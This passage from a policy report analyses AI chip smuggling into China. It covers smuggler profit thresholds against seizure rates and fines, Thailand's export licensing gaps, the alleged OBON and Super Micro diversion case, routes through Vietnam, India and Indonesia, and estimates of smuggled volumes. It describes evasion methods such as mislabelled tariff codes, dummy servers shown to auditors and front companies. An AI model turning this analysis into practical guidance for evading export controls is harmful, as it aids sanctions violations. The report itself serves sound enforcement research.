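*p* < *m* / (1 + *m* + *f*)

Epoch AI suggests that chips resell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. The lowest markup in its list of cases is about 28 per cent, on chips that cost $180 million and resold for $230 million. The table gives the seizure rate at which the profit disappears.

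| Profit margin | No penalty | Penalty equal to the goods' value |
|---|---|---|
| 28% | 22% | 12% |
| 50% | 33% | 20% |
| 100% | 50% | 33% |

Malaysia's estimated seizure rate is 1.6 per cent if the whole trade gap was smuggling and 16 per cent if only a tenth of it was. Only the 16 per cent estimate reaches any threshold in the table, and only for a smuggler with a low margin who also faces a large fine. However, the table uses gross margins. If a smuggler spends half of a 50 per cent markup on brokers and freight, the remaining margin is 25 per cent, and the thresholds fall to 20 per cent without a penalty and 11 per cent with one.

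Actual fines are often tiny. Under Thai customs law, the maximum fine for exporting prohibited goods is 500,000 baht, roughly $15,000, according to Baker McKenzie's *Thailand*. For a shipment as valuable as the one Malaysia seized in October, *f* would be about 0.001, which leaves the threshold at 33 per cent for a smuggler with a 50 per cent margin. The court can also order forfeiture, but the formula already counts the loss of the goods. The only serious deterrent is a prison sentence of up to ten years, which has no obvious monetary equivalent.

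The formula also leaves out smugglers whom investigators catch after the sale. Epoch AI assumes that 25 per cent of diverted computing power has been detected, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent. This is an informed guess based on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Detection is easier than seizure because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments.

If *d* is the chance that a smuggler who has already sold the goods later pays the penalty, smuggling pays while

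*p* < (*m* − *df*) / (1 + *m* + *f* − *df*)

With a margin of 50 per cent, a penalty equal to the goods' value and *d* at 25 per cent, the threshold falls from 20 to 11 per cent. With a penalty of twice the value, it falls to zero, so smuggling would not be profitable even if customs inspected nothing. This is probably too optimistic, because many of the schemes in Epoch AI's count have so far led to no penalty, and a front company can close before anyone collects a fine.

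A low-capacity state would need far more inspections or much better intelligence to raise its seizure rate from 2 to 20 per cent, but its parliament can raise a fine with one vote. A small team with access to sales records and bank accounts could then impose that fine for shipments that left the country years ago. Singapore's police work in roughly this way.

### Thailand's law

Thailand's control law, the Trade Controls on Weapons of Mass Destruction Act of 2019, came into force in January 2020 but did not require exporters to get a licence for the next six and a half years. Rules that took effect in December 2021 instead relied on officials to notice suspicious shipments. The police, the army or the commerce ministry could warn the Department of Foreign Trade, which could then forbid a particular export, re-export or transit. Baker McKenzie points out that this moved the burden of monitoring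 from companies to the government. This system suits a state with good intelligence and poor licensing, but it does little to stop shipments that nobody reports.

In November 2025 Thailand's government approved a licensing scheme to comply with Resolution 1540, according to The Nation Thailand's *Commerce ministry launches ‘licensing’ scheme to control dual-use exports* (2025). Licensing began on 30 July 2026, but only for Category 0 of the control list, which covers nuclear materials and equipment. The Department of Foreign Trade has said more categories may follow by early 2027, according to the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal's guide, *Thailand’s Export Control Regime* (2026). Electronics and computers belong to other categories, so a company can apparently export an AI server from Thailand without a Thai licence. The government has agreed only to study whether to regulate transit and transshipment.

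The customs part of the scheme is well designed because it doesn't rely on officers remembering to check. The customs computer flags certain tariff codes, and exporters can't clear those goods without a licence or an exemption code. But the system depends on the tariff code that the exporter declares, and the servers in both Malaysian seizures travelled as components. Goods declared under an unflagged code would pass through unless an officer opened the crate.

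Expansion would also add to the licensing office's workload. A licence lasts 90 days and covers one shipment of up to five types of product to one recipient, according to PwC Thailand's *Implementation of export control licensing requirement on Dual-Use Items (DUI)* (2026). That is manageable for reactor parts, but if Thailand applied the same rule to its server factories, every shipment would need its own application. The department is considering bulk licences, which would reduce the paperwork but give officers less detail about each shipment.

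### Thailand's data centres

Thailand has 750 billion baht (roughly $23 billion) of data centres planned, according to *US AI Chip Curbs Put Thailand's 750-Billion-Baht Data Centre Pipeline* (Thailand Business News, 2026). *Pegatron unit ASRock Rack wins order to supply 587 GPU servers* (Jing, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese company won an order for 587 servers with Nvidia's B200 chips for one site near Bangkok, almost six times the number Malaysian customs found in its two cases. The customers are to be American companies, so the order is not suspicious, but a customs service that sees many deliveries of this size will find it hard to notice an illicit one.

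Chinese customers are important to the region's plans. Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Test Thailand’s Data Centre Pipeline and Regional Lenders* (2026) estimates that about 32 to 63 per cent of data centre capacity in the ASEAN countries is linked to China. Such a wide range suggests that people disagree about what counts as a link.

Thai officials played down the November 2026 licence requirement. The Bank of Thailand expected a limited effect, subject to conditions (Thailand Business News, *Bank of Thailand Sees Limited Impact from US AI Chip Curbs*, 2026). The commerce ministry said chips from the United States made up only 0.7 per cent of Thailand's chip imports, but it also worried about data-centre investment and asked Washington to clarify the exemptions (Bangkokbiznews, 2026). The 0.7 per cent figure is a poor guide to Thailand's exposure, because the US rule also covers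 chips made in Taiwan.

Thai customs may also have a corruption problem. *Thailand Customs Blacklists 7 Firms in E-Waste Bribery Probe* (Tomas, 2026) reports that customs blacklisted seven import firms in October 2026 after uncovering a scheme to bring in hazardous electronic waste. It partly counts in customs' favour that it found the scheme itself, but if bribes can get waste past customs, they could presumably also help smugglers export servers.

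### The allegations against a Bangkok firm

The largest US smuggling case, announced in March 2026, involves a Southeast Asian buyer that prosecutors call only Company-1. Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026) reported in May that, according to people familiar with the matter, the buyer is OBON Corp., a Bangkok company. Some of the $2.5 billion of servers sold to it allegedly went to Alibaba. At the time, US authorities had not publicly accused either company of wrongdoing.

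The indictment describes a supplier that became suspicious several times. Super Micro audited Company-1 and paused shipments in October 2024, after a rapid rise in sales. Shipments resumed, and the compliance team briefly paused them again in April 2025. Prosecutors allege that $510 million of servers reached China in April and May alone. Before another review that August, one of the accused allegedly set up dummy servers in warehouses for the auditors to see, and Company-1 allegedly paid for one auditor's entertainment. Several days later BIS asked for a hold on all shipments to Company-1, and the hold was still in force in March 2026.

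Alibaba told Bloomberg that it had no business relationship with Super Micro or OBON and had never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres. Siam AI, a Thai cloud company that OBON helped to launch, said it was not involved, complied with US export law and did not share an office with OBON. Its chief executive, who had also run OBON until at least May 2024, said he had left OBON and could not comment on it. Bloomberg could not reach OBON, and a Thai government spokesperson declined to comment. Super Micro pointed out that it did not face charges, and Nvidia said it expected strict compliance from its partners. The three defendants pleaded not guilty.

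OBON's company record was public. According to Thairath, a Thai newspaper, the firm registered in 2018 with capital of 100 million baht, about $3 million, and had one director. Its alleged purchases were worth more than 800 times that capital. Low capital doesn't prove wrongdoing, because a trading firm can buy with its customers' money, but a licensing officer who saw both figures would at least have asked where the servers were going. Thailand had no import or export licence for servers, so no officer had that job.

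Even if the allegations are true, prosecution under Thai law would have been difficult. The 2021 rules concern weapons of mass destruction and might not have covered a sale to a commercial technology company. Prosecutors would have needed to show a false customs declaration or, as in Singapore, fraud against the supplier.

Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), a news site's summary, reports that the US also blacklisted Megaspeed's Thai subsidiary in November, though the rule contains no statement that diversion occurred. Thailand has most of the features associated with leaks, including a fast-growing server trade, transit that the licensing law does not cover, unchecked buyers and data centres with foreign tenants, but it has no customs union or border with China.

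### Vietnam, India, Indonesia and Brazil

C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each, which is less than the value of one of the servers Malaysia seized in October. At $25,000 a chip, that total equals about 540 H100s.

C4ADS could find these shipments only because the trade records named the chips. It would have missed servers declared as pump parts. The data therefore show that routes exist in these countries, but they are very weak evidence of which country the most chips pass through.

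Vietnam is the most worrying of the four. It borders China, builds AI servers for export and is not among the five countries that now need US licences. All Eyes on Wagner (2025), a group of open-source investigators, found six shipments worth $642,060 through Vietnam and Malaysia, some of them from a Vietnamese company linked to a Chinese one. Separately, working with The New York Times, C4ADS found a Vietnamese company that appeared to import servers with restricted chips from Taiwan and export similar hardware. Any one of these cases could be honest resale, but several independent searches have now found this route.

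India appears in the C4ADS data and is also not on the US list. It knows export control well enough to teach other governments' officials, so its presence in the data is another sign that a competent licensing office does not stop small consignments.

In Indonesia's best-known case, INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, rented access to about 2,300 Nvidia chips in Jakarta, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*. The arrangement was legal, but at about 36,000 TPP a chip it comes to some 83 million TPP, seven times the threshold in the November rule. The operator will therefore need a US licence by 17 February 2027 if the arrangement continues and no exemption applies. Ownership is confusing in Indonesia too. One of the blacklisted Megaspeed companies has the prefix "PT", which Indonesian companies use, but Bot Mutiny reports that the rule lists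 it under Malaysia.

There is no comparable public evidence of diversion in Brazil, though American officials may have evidence they have not published. Brazil is not among the routes C4ADS identified or in the US cases Morrison Foerster summarises, and it is far from the buyers.

### How many chips reached China

Three groups have estimated the total. The table uses H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would supply the same computing power.

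| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for a New American Security (CNAS) | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

By Epoch AI's central estimate, smuggled chips would account for about a third of the AI computing power in China. At the top of its range, they would account for most of it.

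Epoch AI reached its figure in two ways. It first added up alleged diversions, adjusted for false allegations and undiscovered cases, and got about 530,000. It then estimated the number of sellers in China's grey market and how much each one handles, and got about 700,000. The similar results lend the figure some support, but they depend heavily on guesses. Assuming a detection rate of 80 per cent instead of 25 would cut the first estimate by more than two-thirds.

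The three estimates are also not fully independent. ChinaTalk projected the CNAS figure for 2024 forward, and Epoch AI based its grey-market model partly on the CNAS method. An error in the assumed sales per Chinese dealer would affect all three.

Two allegations, the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases, account for about 250,000 of the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list, or nine-tenths. No court has ruled on either. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China.

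The Malaysian trade gap provides a rough check on Epoch AI's central figure. At the prices in Epoch AI's cases, about $18,000 to $25,000 per H100-equivalent, $3.2 billion would buy 130,000 to 180,000 of them. Even if the whole gap was smuggled AI servers, it would account for only a fifth to just over a quarter of the central figure. Either that figure is too high, or most of the chips went through other countries or entered China under other descriptions. The Thai allegations make the second explanation plausible.

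### Are chips easier to control than weapons parts?

Enforcers have a great advantage with chips because very few companies make them. The Khan network could order centrifuge parts from an ordinary engineering firm, but no such firm can make a B200. Thailand Business News' *Nvidia Freezes AI Server Deliveries to Thailand and other Southeast Asian countries* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Nvidia told Dell, Super Micro and others to suspend server deliveries to Thailand and other countries in the region. The same outlet's *Washington Chip Curbs Freeze Global Server Shipments* (2026) reports that by early December Nvidia had told suppliers more widely to halt shipments while it adapted to the new rules. No customs service could have stopped so much hardware so quickly. Chipmakers can also require location checks, which have no equivalent for machine tools.

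The opposing argument concerns the buyers. An order for centrifuge parts is suspicious in itself because few organisations want centrifuges, whereas thousands of honest companies want AI servers. A Chinese firm that buys smuggled servers is also usually not breaking Chinese law. Costello (2026), of the data company WireScreen, traced a network of 374 companies that supplied Nvidia chips to the Chinese military and related institutions, often through openly published tenders. He concluded that the controls caused friction and shortages but did not stop access.

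Suppliers also earn money from the sales they are supposed to police. Company-1 was at one point Super Micro's eleventh most profitable customer. *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026) reported that US officials have pointed to gaps in Nvidia's checks on its customers. Nvidia's freeze on deliveries in November also affected honest customers, because stopping all shipments is much easier than telling a genuine data centre from a front.

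Which argument is right depends on how many chips a buyer needs. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, and orders that large go through a few server makers, who can see them. A military laboratory may need only a few dozen. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026, bundled into larger contracts. Supplier control could plausibly prevent most of the large diversions, but it has little chance of stopping purchases like these.

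### Predictions

Early forecasts of chip smuggling did well. *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, a report by the AI policy think tank IAPS, described limited smuggling and warned that larger quantities might follow, which happened. The predictions below are based on the cases, and any of them could prove wrong.

If the five-country licences hold, smuggling should grow through Vietnam and India, which already have small smuggling routes and can receive chips without a new licence. Traders took two to four months to reroute goods to Russia, but chips are scarcer, so the effect may take a year to appear. Either of two signs would support this prediction. Chinese records of server imports from these countries could increasingly exceed the countries' records of exports to China, or Taiwanese GPU exports to them could grow faster than data centre construction there. If neither has happened by the end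 of 2027, the prediction is wrong, and control at the supplier is working better than the Russian sanctions did. The gap between Chinese and Malaysian trade records should shrink over the same period.

American front companies will probably become more valuable too, because the new licences do not apply to firms headquartered in the United States. Prosecutors have already brought several cases against alleged fronts there. At least one US case opened by the end of 2028 will probably involve a company that claimed this exemption. If none does, the exemption's reporting conditions are probably working.

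In Thailand, the next large case will probably begin with a tip, a supplier's audit or an American investigation. It would be a much better sign if a Thai officer refused a licence application, because that would show that the new system can catch more than paperwork errors.

Renting should replace smuggling only for some buyers. Chinese companies could legally rent chips abroad throughout 2024 and 2025, yet smugglers still moved hundreds of thousands of chips, so many buyers evidently wanted the hardware itself. Price limits this preference. If a $25,000 chip costs 50 per cent more on the grey market, the extra $12,500 adds about 48 cents an hour over three years of constant use. A buyer with no other reason to own the chip should rent whenever a foreign data centre charges less than 48 cents an hour above the normal cost.

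As smuggled hardware becomes scarcer and more expensive, buyers who need less than the 12 million TPP threshold should therefore be the first to switch to renting. Large buyers will switch only if the remote access rule is weak in practice. The February 2027 deadline is an early test of the rule. If, by the end of 2027, BIS has not refused chips to any operator for missing the deadline, large Chinese customers should be renting openly above the threshold, and smuggled shipments should fall.

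Resale prices in China would help show which of these is happening. If shipments fall and the markup rises, the controls are hurting buyers. If both fall, buyers have found a substitute, which could be rented chips, Chinese chips or the H200s that Washington now licenses for sale to China.
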